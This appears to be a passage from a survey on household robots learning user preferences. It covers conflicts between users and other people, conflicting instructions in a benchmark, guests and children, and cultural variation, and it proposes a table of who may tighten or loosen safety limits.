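*COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts between a robot's user and other people. In their example, a robot has to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there. It could wait, use another sink, ask the user or tell the person to leave. The user chooses a response and a level of urgency for each of 20 sample conflicts, and GPT-4o uses these choices to predict what the user would want in a new conflict.

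The system recognised 77% of conflicts in a test, compared with 50% for GPT-4o alone. The researchers built an interface for rating the predicted responses but report no ratings. The system is also unfair to other people because it considers only the user's preferences. If the user is in a hurry, it may favour sending the other person away from the sink, regardless of what that person wants.

Current policies handle conflicting instructions poorly. When LIBERO-PeRM gave a policy a task and an incompatible preference, the policy followed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest. The benchmark doesn't test whether a policy would detect the conflict or ask about it.

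Guests and children raise a different problem, because they may never have given the robot feedback. A guest who steps back still shows that the robot is too close, and the robot should respond without waiting for the owner's approval. A child's wishes should also count, but a child shouldn't be able to make the robot less careful by shouting "faster!"

None of these studies measures how preferences differ between cultures, and their samples are too small to do so. Customs vary on matters a robot would have to handle, such as how close to stand or whether to present an object with both hands. Developers could use local customs as a starting point, but a family may not follow them, so the family's own feedback should quickly take priority.

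### What no preference may override

Sethuraman and colleagues separate preferences from objectives that always apply. If a user's comment conflicts with avoiding collisions or reaching the goal, their system is supposed to reject it. A household robot needs a longer list of such objectives, starting with the injury limits from earlier sections. The rule proposed there for judged limits can also cover preferences, so that a preference may tighten a fixed limit but never loosen it.

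Other limits depend on whose body or property is at stake. The following division is a proposal.

| Limit | Who may tighten it | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed that could injure someone | Anyone | Nobody in the home |
| Touching or approaching a person | That person | That person, or a parent for a small child, within the injury limits |
| Noise in shared rooms | Any resident | The residents together |
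| Care with a possession | Its owner | Its owner, if nobody else is at risk |

Under this division, an owner could let the robot handle an old chair roughly but couldn't let it hug a guest who didn't want a hug. Letting anyone tighten a limit also has drawbacks. One resident could demand so much quiet that the robot never helps another wash. A child could shout "stop" while the robot is helping a grandparent out of a chair. The robot should take the request seriously, but it has to get the grandparent safely seated before it lets go.
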